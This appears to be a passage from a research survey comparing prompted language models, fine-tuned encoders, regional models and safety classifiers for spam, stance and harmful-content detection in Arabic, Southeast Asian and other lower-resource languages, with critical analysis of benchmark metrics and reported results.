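Much recent work on spam in these languages builds or improves trained filters. *Hybrid Machine Learning Model for Detecting Bangla Smishing Text* (2025) combines BERT with a network that processes individual characters, which should help when a scammer changes a letter or two. *Using Machine Learning to Detect Fraudulent SMSs in Chichewa* (2025) addresses fraud in a language of southern Africa, and *BamiBERT* (2026) compares fine-tuned encoders on several Vietnamese tasks, including detecting spam reviews.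 There seems to be no study from 2025 or 2026 that gives F1 scores for a prompted model and a trained filter on the same spam in a lower-resource language, so it is unknown which approach performs better, or by how much.

Disguised wording could cause trouble for prompted models too. *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"* (2026), a study of coded language in Chinese reviews, cites benchmarks on which language models struggled with substituted characters and often relied on memorised patterns. It also shows that customers, not just spammers, disguise words. They write "newspaper eat", which sounds like "not tasty" in Chinese, to keep filters from detecting a bad review. A filter that treated every disguised word as a sign of spam would remove honest complaints.

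### Stance is not sentiment

Stance differs from sentiment, the positive or negative feeling that a text expresses. *Mawqif-XT* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from Arabic Twitter where the two don't match. One author complains about vague plans, costly committees and foreign consultants because he wants Egypt to build its own electric car. His tweet is negative in tone but in favour of electric cars. Another proudly describes driving his mother, sister, wife and daughter, and calls it an honour to look after them. His tone is warm, but he opposes letting women drive.

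A classifier that detects hostility would misread both tweets. A prompt that doesn't name a target has a similar problem. For example, Li and colleagues asked models whether a text "has negative stance speech", so a model could only guess the target or judge the tone.

People also find stance harder to label than spam. In *Mawqif-XT*, agreement among the three annotators was 0.56 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.96 for *health related spam campaigns*, a dataset of 3,000 tweets from trending Arabic hashtags. About two-thirds of the stance disagreements were over whether a tweet took a side, not which side it took.

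### The usual metric

Researchers usually score stance detection by averaging the F1 scores on "for" and "against", leaving out the score on "neither", the label for neutral posts. Neutral posts still affect the result, because labelling one as "for" creates a false positive for that class, but a classifier gets no direct credit for recognising them.

Suppose a test set has 45 posts that favour a target, 45 that oppose it and 10 that are neutral. Classifier A labels every post as favouring or opposing the target, while classifier B labels some posts as neither.

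| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| 45 posts for the target | 38 for, 7 against | 34 for, 5 against, 6 neither |
| 45 posts against the target | 38 against, 7 for | 34 against, 5 for, 6 neither |
| 10 neutral posts | 5 for, 5 against | 8 neither, 1 for, 1 against |
| F1 on "for" | 76 / (76 + 12 + 7) = 0.80 | 68 / (68 + 6 + 11) = 0.80 |
| F1 on "against" | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 on "neither" | 0 | 16 / (16 + 12 + 2) = 0.53 |
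| Usual metric (two classes) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Macro-F1 (three classes) | 0.53 | 0.71 |

The two classifiers score the same on the usual metric, although A wrongly assigns an opinion to every neutral author. If half the posts were neutral and each classifier kept the same error rates, their scores would fall to 0.56 for A and 0.73 for B.

Real discussions probably contain more neutral posts than the benchmarks do. For *Mawqif-XT*, the researchers excluded news accounts and then reviewed the remaining tweets by hand, keeping only 332 of the 5,006 they had collected about electric cars. A fifth of those 332 were still neutral.

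### Two meanings of "zero-shot"

Some stance papers use "zero-shot" for classifiers that were trained to detect stance in posts about other targets. "Cross-target" is a better term for these classifiers, because it distinguishes them from prompted models, which have had no stance training.

The Arabic data makes the difference measurable. The original Mawqif dataset has 4,121 tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, digital transformation and women's empowerment. *Mawqif-XT* adds 996 tweets about women driving, electric cars and a three-term school year. The table gives the usual two-class metric for some of the models that Albalawi and colleagues tested. The encoders were trained only on the original Mawqif topics, and the language models were prompted without examples.

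| Model | Method | Original topics | Women driving | Electric cars and school terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AraBERT-twitter | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| MARBERT | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.72 |
| XLM-R (base) | Fine-tuned encoder | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B (2024) | Zero-shot prompt | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| JAIS 70B | Zero-shot prompt | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
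| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | Zero-shot prompt | 0.79 | 0.67 | 0.66 |

AraBERT-twitter and Qwen score about the same on the original topics, and Qwen leads by 9 points on women driving. Comparing AraBERT-twitter's 0.84 from one paper with Qwen's "zero-shot" 0.74 from another would wrongly suggest that training beats prompting by 10 points, because the two scores are for different tweets. AraBERT-twitter had learned from 3,502 labelled tweets when it scored 0.65, so that score does not show how a model performs without stance training.

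The unfamiliar topic explains only part of AraBERT-twitter's 19-point drop. Qwen drops by 11 points without having trained on any topic, which suggests that the tweets about women driving are harder. The missing topic training would then account for about 8 points. This estimate is rough, partly because Mawqif has been public since 2022 and Qwen's training data may include it.

A second comparison keeps the topic the same. Arabic encoders scored 4 to 6 points higher on women's empowerment when that topic was in their training data, and multilingual encoders scored 10 to 13 points higher. The two sets of test tweets overlap but aren't identical, so this comparison is also approximate, but both comparisons suggest that stance classifiers score noticeably lower when public debate moves to a new topic.

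### The 2026 Arabic competition

The first StanceEval competition, in 2024, used the same three topics for training and testing. The second used the new topics. *StanceEval 2026* (Albalawi, Albadi and colleagues, 2026) reports results from 21 teams on women driving and 13 on electric cars and school terms. The table shows several of these results, again on the two-class metric.

| Team | Method | Women driving | Electric cars and school terms |
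|---|---|---|---|
| Razan Alsulieman | Fine-tuned MARBERT | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| saliyah | Few-shot prompts to small Arabic-capable models | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| JLShen | Votes from several commercial models; for the second test, zero-shot prompts with notes on each topic | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| ZHR | Few-shot prompts to Gemma-4-31B, combined with LoRA-tuned models | 0.90 | 0.94 |

The leading systems all relied on large language models, while teams that only fine-tuned encoders finished lower. Newer models and better prompts both seem to help. The HardStance team gave a single open model, Gemma-4-31B, some history of the women-driving debate and advice on dialect and implied opinions. This system scored 0.87, compared with 0.74 for the older and larger Qwen 2.5 with a plain prompt.

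By contrast, the survey *Evaluating Arabic Large Language Models* (2025) reports a 2024 comparison across 61 Arabic datasets in which specialised models outperformed zero-shot prompting. That comparison covered many tasks and older models such as GPT-4, so it doesn't contradict the 2026 result. The StanceEval organisers' own encoders also had no labelled posts on the test topics.

The highest scores probably overstate how well these systems would work on a platform. JLShen used its leaderboard scores to infer which kinds of error it was making, then adjusted its answers accordingly. Another team, Thakaa, matched its labels to the published number of tweets in each class. A platform has no leaderboard, and it is often trying to find out the share of users on each side.

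The competition's metric also leaves out the F1 on "neither", the class on which some systems did poorly. This F1 can be calculated as three times the three-class average minus twice the two-class average. For JLShen on women driving, it is 3 × 0.665 − 2 × 0.899 = 0.20. CAMeLBERT, one of the organisers' encoders, scored zero because it recognised none of the 34 neutral tweets. The organisers say that systems tuned for the two-class metric often labelled headlines and factual reports as taking a side. On electric cars and school terms, the best systems had an F1 on "neither" above 0.7.

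Both winners scored higher on the supposedly more distant topics than on women driving, which is related to women's empowerment. But 70% of the tweets about school terms are against the change, often bluntly, while the debate about women driving is evenly split and full of sarcasm and conditional support. The comparison therefore reflects topic difficulty more than how well stance training transfers.

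### Stance in other languages

There is little recent evidence outside Arabic. *TTLab at StanceEval-2026* (2026) mentions stance datasets in Chinese, Turkish, Czech and Italian. The multilingual x-stance dataset contains comments by Swiss election candidates in German, French and Italian, all of which have plenty of digital text. Researchers can use it to test whether a classifier transfers between languages and political questions, but not how a model handles a language that barely appears in its training data.

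No recent study seems to compare prompted and trained models on stance detection in Tigrinya, Bengali or Roman Urdu. The Arabic results may not apply to these languages, because Arabic has far more digital text and several encoders of its own. They may not hold for all Arabic dialects either, since much of the *Mawqif-XT* data is in Gulf and Saudi dialects.

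## Regional language models and local moderation classifiers

A regional language model may handle local slang and dialects better than the general-purpose model it was adapted from, but it isn't reliably better at recognising harmful posts. When researchers only prompt the models, regional and general models of similar size score about the same, and a larger general model often scores higher than both. Training on examples labelled by local standards helps more, but mostly with posts from the same place as the examples.

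### How developers make a regional model

Developers usually adapt a general-purpose model to make a regional one, and rarely train one from scratch. For example, AI Singapore, a national research programme, adapted NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 models to make SEA-LION v4.8, which it tested in September 2026. The model covers Southeast Asian languages and comes in two sizes, with 30 billion and 120 billion weights.

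The first step is continued pretraining, in which the model keeps predicting the next piece of a text, as in its original training, but on text the developers choose for the region. The smaller SEA-LION model trained on 150 billion tokens, or word pieces. These included instructions and answers in Burmese, Indonesian, Malay, Tamil and Vietnamese, and regional text paired with English translations. AI Singapore added mathematics and code so that the model wouldn't lose its existing skills.

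Developers can also change the tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens. A tokeniser made mainly for English keeps common English words whole but breaks Tamil words into fragments. Nemotron's tokeniser produces about five times as many tokens for Tamil, Khmer and Lao as the previous SEA-LION tokeniser did, so the same text takes more computation to process. Adding new tokens to the vocabulary would help, but the model would then need training to use them. AI Singapore kept Nemotron's tokeniser and lists this as a limitation.

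In the last step, instruction tuning, the model learns from requests paired with good answers. SEA-LION v4.8 also generated its own answers, which a much larger Nemotron model scored token by token.

None of these steps necessarily teaches a model what moderators would allow. A model trained to predict the next word on a forum full of insults can learn what an insult means and whom it targets, but it can also learn that the insult is very common there. Instruction tuning covers moderation only if the developers include examples of it.

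SEA-LION v4.8 is an example of how widely the two skills can differ in one model. AI Singapore's test suite, SEA-HELM, includes a safety task in which the model judges whether a request to a chatbot, or the chatbot's reply, is harmful. A score of 0 is no better than guessing, and 100 is perfect.

| Language | Nemotron 3 Nano, 30B | SEA-LION v4.8, 30B | Nemotron 3 Super, 120B | SEA-LION v4.8, 120B |
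|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.2 |
| Filipino | 32.8 | 37.9 | 45.2 | 41.9 |
| Indonesian | 54.4 | 46.1 | 55.2 | 49.3 |
| Malay | 27.3 | 24.6 | 21.4 | 34.7 |
| Tamil | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 65.6 |
| Thai | 56.7 | 45.8 | 30.4 | 32.3 |
| Vietnamese | 40.5 | 48.8 | 47.4 | 47.5 |

The smaller model scores 75 for understanding Tamil text, compared with 19 for Nemotron 3 Nano, but its safety score in Tamil is still 0. Its average safety score across the seven languages is 29.0, slightly lower than Nano's 30.2 but higher than the 24.4 of a newer Nemotron model of the same size.

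The larger model averages 40.2, compared with 28.5 for Nemotron 3 Super. More than 90% of that difference comes from Tamil and Burmese, where Nemotron scored 0. The prompts are in the language being tested, so part of the difference may come from better comprehension of the question rather than better classification of harmful content.

### GPT-4o and ALLaM on Saudi tweets

ALLaM is an Arabic–English model from Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, so it should do well on Saudi tweets. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects* (Fallatah, 2025) compared it with three general models on 1,600 Saudi tweets, half of them offensive. A second sample of about the same size kept the dataset's original share of offensive tweets, 27%. Each table cell gives F1 with zero, one and three examples in the prompt.

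| Model | 50% offensive | 27% offensive (macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83, 0.85, 0.86 | 0.84, 0.82, 0.84 |
| Llama 3 | 0.79, 0.82, 0.83 | 0.80, 0.79, 0.82 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.79, 0.80, 0.82 | 0.72, 0.70, 0.79 |
| ALLaM 7B | 0.75, 0.78, 0.81 | 0.78, 0.76, 0.79 |

GPT-4o leads ALLaM in every setting by 5 to 8 points, but it is almost certainly a much larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of regional training. Gemma-2 9B, which is closer to ALLaM in size, leads it by 1 to 4 points on the balanced sample. On the other sample, ALLaM leads Gemma by 6 points with zero or one example, and the two tie with three examples.

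Fallatah read 60 misclassified tweets, 15 from each of the four models. About 30% contained implicit hate and 20% were ambiguous because of dialect. In one tweet, the writer claims never to have heard of "this custom" in their own region, which implies that the people who practise it are outsiders. Regional training ought to prevent such errors, but the published breakdown pools the four models, so it doesn't show whether ALLaM made fewer of them.

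In the balanced sample, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 17.5% of harmless tweets and missed 9.9% of offensive ones. In the unbalanced sample, it wrongly flagged 12.1% and missed 17.1%. Fallatah attributes the difference to a bias towards the more common class, but chance in which tweets or prompt examples were drawn is a more likely cause. A prompted model judges each tweet separately, with no information about how common offensive tweets are in the sample.

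The study doesn't show whether a classifier trained on these Saudi tweets would do better. Its only baseline is an encoder that other developers had fine-tuned on different Arabic toxic-language data. That encoder scored 0.71 on the balanced sample.

### Posts, requests and replies

Much of the recent work on regional moderation concerns chatbots rather than social media. A platform judges posts that other people will read, while a chatbot's operator has to judge both the user's request and the model's reply. The question "How do I get into my neighbour's phone?" contains no insult, and many platforms would leave it up as a post, but a chatbot that answered it in detail could be helping with a crime. A harmful request can also get a harmless reply, such as a refusal.

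A safeguard, or guardrail, is a filter for requests to a language model and the model's replies. It has to recognise dangerous instructions and misinformation as well as hate, so a high score is only weak evidence that it would catch a coded insult in a comment.

For *ArabicDialectSafety* (Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues, 2026), native speakers wrote 24,051 requests in standard Arabic and five dialects, about 80% of them harmful. With 14 examples in the prompt, two Arabic models, Fanar-9B and Jais-2-8B, had macro-F1 scores of 0.73 and 0.74. Two general models of similar size, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, also scored 0.73 and 0.74.

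Fine-tuning made far more difference. MARBERTv2, an encoder pre-trained on about a billion Arabic tweets, reached 0.95 after Zaghouani and colleagues fine-tuned it on the task, though only 0.85 in Moroccan Arabic. A simple classifier based on words and letter sequences reached 0.93, so the test may be easier than real moderation. The fraud, bullying and hate-speech categories contain no harmless requests, so a classifier could label a request harmful from a word such as "scam" alone.

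Some regional safeguards also check whether a reply fits local cultural norms, a standard few platforms would apply. *FanarGuard* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025) describes a filter for Arabic and English chatbots, trained to score each reply separately for safety and for fit with norms widely held in Arab societies. If a user asks whether it is all right to eat frog meat, a reply calling it a delicacy is safe but conflicts with many Arabic speakers' dietary norms.

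FanarGuard's cultural scores differed from human ratings by 0.79 points on average, about as much as the human raters differed from each other (0.80). General models with a cultural instruction in the prompt differed from the human ratings by 0.91. On public safety tests, FanarGuard's F1 was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for the best general filter, which is about four times its size. Its advantage was in judging regional norms, including on topics such as frog meat, where a platform would have little reason to remove posts.

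### LionGuard, a classifier for Singapore

Developers can also build a classifier for one place without first making a regional language model. Foo and Khoo (2024) did this in *LionGuard* for Singlish, which borrows from Chinese, Malay and Tamil. A moderator in Singapore has to know, for example, that "ceca", the abbreviation of a trade agreement with India, is also a slur for Indian nationals. Foo and Khoo collected 138,000 comments from Singaporean forums and had three language models label them. The resulting classifier beat widely used moderation services by 14% at separating safe from unsafe comments.

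Its successor covers Singlish, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil. Tan, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *LionGuard 2*, built it in four steps:

1. They gathered 26,207 texts. More than three-quarters were comments from Singaporean forums, and the rest were comments rewritten as chatbot requests and public English data.
2. They compared six language models with six human annotators and chose the three that agreed best with the humans: Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku. These labelled every text, and the researchers discarded texts on which the three disagreed.
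3. They ran each text through an OpenAI embedding model, which turns it into a list of 3,072 numbers representing its meaning. They did not change this model.
4. They trained a small neural network to turn those numbers into scores for six kinds of harm, some with two levels of severity, and an overall score for "unsafe".

The network has only 850,000 weights, and developers can retrain it in under two minutes without a graphics processor. In an early experiment, Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned LlamaGuard-3 8B, a general safeguard, with LoRA. It scored 4 points higher on Singlish but about the same on their own test set. Training it took 16 hours.

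Almost none of the training text was purely Chinese, Malay or Tamil, but the classifier handles these languages because the embedding model assigns similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, even across languages. Adding Malay and Tamil machine translations of the Singlish comments to a Singlish-only training set lowered F1 in Tamil from 0.51 to 0.23, perhaps because the translations lost the insults.

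The table gives F1 on the unsafe class for RabakBench, a test made largely from Singaporean forum posts.

| System | Singlish | Malay | Chinese | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LionGuard 2 | 0.88 | 0.88 or 0.78 | 0.78 or 0.88 | 0.67 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.07 |
| Azure AI Content Safety | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Google Model Armor | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| AWS Bedrock Guardrails | 0.70 | – | 0.21 | – |

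The paper is inconsistent about which of two LionGuard 2 scores is for Malay and which is for Chinese, but LionGuard 2 outperforms the commercial services in both languages either way. In Tamil, it scores lower than Google's service. Native speakers also wrote another 108 Tamil cases to trick the filters. LionGuard 2 classified only 41% of these correctly, while flagging every case would have been correct 67% of the time.

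The comparison favours LionGuard 2 in two ways. Several of LionGuard 2's researchers also created RabakBench, which uses the same categories of harm as LionGuard 2, while the commercial services define harm differently. Tan and colleagues also used a threshold of 0.5 for every system, which may not suit the others. On general English tests, LionGuard 2 does not consistently lead. For example, it scores 0.71 on OpenAI's moderation dataset, compared with 0.77 for OpenAI's own service and 0.82 for LlamaGuard-3 8B.

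Still, training on local text clearly helped. The classifier averaged 0.80 across the tests when trained only on Singaporean comments, and 0.45 when trained only on public English data. But it depends on general-purpose models, which supplied its embeddings and labels. With any of the five other embedding models, its F1 on Singlish fell to 0.64 or lower. All the models tested did poorly on Tamil, including sarvam-m, which Tan and colleagues describe as centred on Tamil.

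LionGuard 2 runs on the Singapore government's platform for AI applications, where it screens requests to chatbots and the chatbots' replies. The study doesn't compare it with a strong language model given the rules in a prompt. Since such models produced its labels, its main advantage over them may be speed and cost.

### SEA-SafeguardBench and SEA-Guard

*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) is a test of local harms beyond Singapore. It contains 13,830 requests and 7,810 replies in English and seven Southeast Asian languages. One of its three parts consists of existing English tests, with translations that native speakers checked. The other two parts concern local culture.

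In the first cultural part, native speakers picked local topics and wrote harmless and harmful requests about them. One harmful request was for a post claiming that sky lanterns don't disturb aircraft. The second part contains requests for a chatbot to write content encouraging things people should not do in each country. GPT-4o wrote the replies, and four annotators labelled each request and reply. Cases without a clear majority, such as some criticism of Thailand's royal family, were labelled "sensitive". For scoring, the researchers counted sensitive requests as safe and sensitive replies as harmful.

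Much the same team then trained safeguards for the region in *SEA-Guard* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2026). They used language models to write requests and replies about 53 kinds of cultural topic, such as food, festivals and politics. A model then scored each text ten times on a five-step scale from 0 (safe) to 1 (harmful). Texts with an average score above 0.66 were labelled "harmful", so six scores of 0.5 and four of 1 were enough. Filtering left about 870,000 examples per language. Native speakers checked a sample and rated 8% of it as poor in both writing and labelling.

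The table shows average precision in the seven Southeast Asian languages, leaving out the English versions. The last row shows the expected score for a random ordering.

| Model | Kind | Requests by native speakers | Requests to break local norms | Replies to the norm-breaking requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | General, zero-shot | 0.98 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Gemma-3 27B | General, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
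| SEA-LION v4 27B | Regional, zero-shot | 0.97 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | General safeguard | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.73 |
| LlamaGuard-3 8B | General safeguard | 0.96 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| LionGuard 2 | Singapore classifier | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| SEA-Guard-12B | Regional safeguard | 0.99 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Random ordering | – | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.38 |

Nearly every model does well on the requests that native speakers wrote. A festival's name in a request doesn't confuse a model if the intent is clear. Scores are much lower on norm-breaking requests, but part of the drop occurs because only 22% of them count as harmful, compared with half of the others.

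The fairest test of continued pretraining here compares SEA-LION v4 27B with Gemma-3 27B, the general model AI Singapore built it from. Their scores differ by less than 1 point in all three columns. Adding an instruction to consider the country's cultural norms raised SEA-LION's score on norm-breaking requests by 7 points, to 0.72, but lowered GPT-4o's by 1.5 points and Llama-3.3 70B's by 2.7. In *SEA-SafeguardBench*, Tasawong and colleagues conclude that the instruction helps only models that already have knowledge of the culture. That is plausible, but they didn't test the instruction on Gemma-3, so the gain could come from something SEA-LION shares with Gemma-3.

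The *SEA-Guard* paper reports that SEA-Guard outperforms other safeguards, but it leaves prompted general models out of that comparison. Those models do as well on requests. Averaged over both cultural parts, including the English versions, SEA-Guard-12B scores 0.80 on requests, GPT-4o 0.80 and Gemma-3 27B 0.82. On replies, SEA-Guard-12B leads clearly with 0.74, against 0.63 for GPT-4o and 0.66 for Gemma-3 27B. But Qwen3Guard, which has no special focus on Southeast Asia, scores 0.73 on replies, so much of SEA-Guard's lead over the prompted models there probably comes from training as a safeguard.

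Starting from a regional model doesn't seem to have mattered much either. Tasawong and colleagues built the 4B and 8B versions of SEA-Guard from SEA-LION models and the 12B version from Gemma-3, but all three score within 1 point of each other on requests.

LionGuard 2's low scores show how poorly a local classifier can transfer. Its developers trained it on Singaporean harms and did not target five of the seven languages. SEA-SafeguardBench also gives some support to the concern about LionGuard 2's threshold. It found that F1 for two general safeguards, LlamaGuard-3 8B and ShieldGemma 9B, peaked at thresholds of about 0.1, so a comparison at 0.5 can make such systems look worse than they are.

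A safeguard that scores well on the cultural cases might not suit a social platform. The annotators for Myanmar marked as harmful a request for a blog post saying that criticism of Buddhism is acceptable. Many platforms allow criticism of a religion and ban only attacks on its followers, so a safeguard that had learned the annotators' standard could remove posts that those platforms allow.

### Where regional training helps

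Regional pretraining has a better record in small encoders fine-tuned on the task. TiRoBERTa beat XLM-R at detecting abuse in Tigrinya, and Arabic encoders beat it at detecting stance on familiar topics. A small multilingual encoder divides its limited capacity among 100 languages, so specialising in one can free up a lot of it. A general model with tens of billions of weights has more capacity, and its training data probably already includes plenty of Arabic and Indonesian text.

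If that explanation is right, regional pretraining should help large models most in languages that the original developers neglected. The gains of the larger SEA-LION v4.8 in Tamil and Burmese fit this pattern, though the smaller version gained nothing on safety in either language. Testing the idea more widely will be difficult because multilingual safety benchmarks have systematic gaps in how they cover such languages, as Mustafa and Wu found in an audit included in the Journal of Online Trust and Safety's *Special Issue on Digital Intersectionality and Marginalization in the Majority World* (2026).

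## Models fine-tuned on cultural values: CultureLLM and CulturePark

A regional language model learns how people in a place write, but a moderator also needs to know what those people find offensive. Cultural fine-tuning is meant to teach a model this without any labelled posts. The claim that it improves moderation comes from two 2024 systems, CultureLLM and CulturePark, which share several developers. Their developers reported large gains over GPT-3.5, the 2023 model they started from. When other researchers reran the CultureLLM method on newer open models, most of the benefit disappeared.

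### How CultureLLM turns a survey into training data

The World Values Survey asks people in dozens of countries the same questions about family, religion, politics and other subjects. Li and colleagues used 50 of these questions to build CultureLLM, a set of models for nine cultures: Arabic, Bengali, Chinese, English, German, Korean, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish. They used language as a stand-in for culture. Where several countries share a language, they picked representative countries and averaged their answers, so the "Arabic" answers are the average for Jordan and Iraq.

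Fifty examples are very few for fine-tuning, so the researchers multiplied them by rewording the questions. One survey item asks whether people agree that "One of my main goals in life has been to make my parents ...". It becomes training data in four steps:

1. GPT-4 rewrites the statement with different sentence structures but the same meaning.
2. A program uses an embedding model to compare each version with the original and discards any whose meaning is too far off. Five versions remain.
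3. The program blanks out some of the nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs in each version, and GPT-4 suggests synonyms to fill the gaps. After another similarity check, two variants of each version remain.
4. Every variant gets the survey answer that the culture's respondents gave to the original question.

This adds ten new examples per question, or 500 in all, to the 50 originals. Every culture's model trains on the same questions but with different answers. For "men make better political leaders than women do", the Arabic model learns to answer "strongly agree" and the English model "disagree". All the text is in English, and none of it trains the model to label posts. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 on this data through OpenAI's service cost about $6 per culture.

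The rewording sometimes changes the meaning. One published variant turns a wish to make one's parents proud into a wish to "bring vanity to my parents". Still, 50 people studying English rated 100 pairs of original and reworded sentences at 4.6 out of 5 for similarity of meaning.

Li and colleagues tested the models on 59 public datasets for hate speech, offensive language, spam and related tasks. They report that CultureLLM scored on average 8.1% higher than GPT-3.5 and 9.5% higher than Google's Gemini Pro, and about as high as GPT-4. They don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative increases. If GPT-3.5 averaged 0.60, an 8.1-point gain would give 0.68, and an 8.1% relative gain would give 0.65.

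The results varied by culture and by the amount of training data. Korean showed no clear improvement. Training on the 50 original questions alone helped with some tasks and hurt others. Adding 500 reworded examples worked best, and adding 1,000 lowered the scores on every task. The same method raised the average score of Llama-2-70B, an open model from 2023, by only 2.17%.

### CulturePark's simulated conversations

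Rewording a question adds no information about why people hold a view. *CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) tried to supply those reasons by generating conversations between characters from different cultures. GPT-3.5 plays both characters in each conversation. Lily, who comes from an English-speaking culture, leads, and the other character is a delegate from one of eight cultures, such as Abdul for Arabic or Javier for Spanish.

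Each conversation starts from one of about 4,100 items from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center's surveys of global attitudes. The prompt includes the survey answer for the delegate's culture and tells the characters to stay true to their cultures. Without this instruction, Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents. In a conversation about making one's parents proud, Abdul strongly agrees with the goal, while Lily partly agrees but wants to balance family expectations against personal happiness.

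GPT-4 then extracts the delegate's opinions as plain statements, for example that an Arab person sees their parents' happiness as their own success. A verification step removes statements that are off topic or contradict the survey answer. A program then groups similar statements and keeps one from each group. The researchers use the remaining 41,000 examples to fine-tune a separate copy of GPT-3.5 for each culture.

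Li and colleagues report that these models beat GPT-4 at moderation tasks in five of the eight cultures and came close in the other three. The claim is striking because GPT-3.5 is weaker than GPT-4 and also wrote the conversations. They also measured how much each stage of data preparation contributed. The table shows average F1 in four of the cultures.

| Training data | Arabic | Bengali | Chinese | Portuguese |
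|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (GPT-3.5) | 0.370 | 0.542 | 0.448 | 0.593 |
| Extracted opinions | 0.451 | 0.622 | 0.636 | 0.594 |
| After verification | 0.486 | 0.635 | 0.678 | 0.604 |
| After removing repetition | 0.514 | 0.644 | 0.692 | 0.603 |

Most of the gain in Arabic, Bengali and Chinese comes from unverified opinions, although the prompts had already steered the delegates towards the survey answers. Portuguese scores barely change at any stage. The largest gain, in Chinese, is an average over only two tests, one for social bias and one for spam, and it is unclear why opinions about parents or politicians would help a model recognise spam.

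### The argument for cultural tuning

The case for both systems depends on a chain of claims:

1. Survey answers express a culture's values.
2. Those values guide people's judgments about which posts are harmful.
3. A model fine-tuned on the answers learns the values and applies them to posts.
4. The model's labels therefore agree more often with those of local annotators.

To link values to judgments, Li and colleagues rely on a theory from psychology that people's behaviour is consistent with their attitudes. Their own evidence is limited to the higher F1 scores, which could have another cause.

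Before tuning, GPT-3.5 often answered with general advice to be respectful or replied that it couldn't judge a sentence without context. After tuning, it usually gave a clear opinion. A scoring program needs one of the permitted labels, so a model that learns to give short, definite answers can score higher without learning anything about a culture.

Two other results in the paper fit this explanation. Adding Wikipedia text about the culture to the prompt hardly changed GPT-3.5's scores, so extra cultural information alone didn't help. CultureLLM also matched or exceeded GPT-3.5 on most of the paper's general reasoning tests. Li and colleagues suggest a hidden relation between cultural data and reasoning, but a general improvement in answering questions directly would explain this more simply.

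If the gains come from cultural values, a model tuned on Bengali survey answers should do better on Bengali posts than one tuned on Turkish survey answers. If the gains come from clearer answers, the culture surveyed should make little difference.

### The method on newer open models

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) reran the CultureLLM method on open models from 2024. They used LoRA to train a separate adapter on the survey answers of each of ten cultures (the original nine and Greek). They tested the adapters on the datasets that CultureLLM's developers had used.

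The table shows average F1 when each culture's adapter judges posts from its own culture. It also shows the share of invalid answers, meaning outputs that cannot be read as one of the permitted labels.

| Model | F1 before tuning | F1 after tuning | Invalid before | Invalid after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 0.238 | 0.272 | 20.1% | 14.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, instruction-tuned | 0.300 | 0.280 | 21.2% | 10.8% |
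| Gemma-2-9B, instruction-tuned | 0.404 | 0.392 | 11.75% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned | 0.491 | 0.485 | 6.8% | 0% |

Only the base version of Llama improved. This version had not been trained to follow instructions. Its F1 rose by 3.4 points while its invalid answers fell by 5.4 percentage points, so better formatting could explain much of the gain. The instruction-tuned Llama, which a platform would be more likely to prompt, got slightly worse.

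Gemma's result is the most informative. Its invalid answers fell from 11.75% to zero after tuning (another table in the paper gives the starting figure as 13.2%), but its F1 also fell by about a point. If tuning had taught Gemma something useful about each culture, its score should have risen both from that knowledge and from the drop in invalid answers.

The changes in individual languages also don't follow a cultural pattern. On Spanish posts, the instruction-tuned Llama lost 13 points, while Gemma gained 10 and Qwen gained 6, although all three were trained on the same Spanish survey answers. On Bengali posts, Llama and Qwen each gained less than half a point and Gemma lost nearly 7.

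### Whether an adapter suits its own culture

Adilazuarda and colleagues also tested every adapter on every culture's posts. To summarise the results, they devised a cultural distinctiveness score, C-DIST. For each culture, they divide the F1 of its own adapter by the highest F1 that any adapter achieved on its posts. C-DIST is the average of these ratios. If Mᵢⱼ is the F1 of culture i's adapter on culture j's posts, and there are n cultures, then:

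C-DIST = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ)

An invented example with two cultures shows how it works:

| Adapter | F1 on Bengali posts | F1 on Turkish posts |
|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Turkish | 0.75 | 0.50 |

On Bengali posts, the Bengali adapter's ratio is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. On Turkish posts, the Turkish adapter is the best, so its ratio is 1. C-DIST is (0.80 + 1) / 2 = 0.90. Despite this high score, a platform would do best to use the Turkish adapter for both languages.

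With survey data alone, the instruction-tuned Llama had a C-DIST of 0.76. In the published table of ratios, a culture's own adapter ranked first on posts from only two of the ten cultures, Chinese and Spanish, compared with the one in ten expected from random rankings. The Bengali adapter scored lowest on Bengali posts, while the Spanish adapter scored highest on eight cultures' posts, including Arabic and Bengali. These adapter rankings are uncertain. The text instead describes every adapter as improving results on Spanish posts, which suggests that the table's rows and columns may be swapped.

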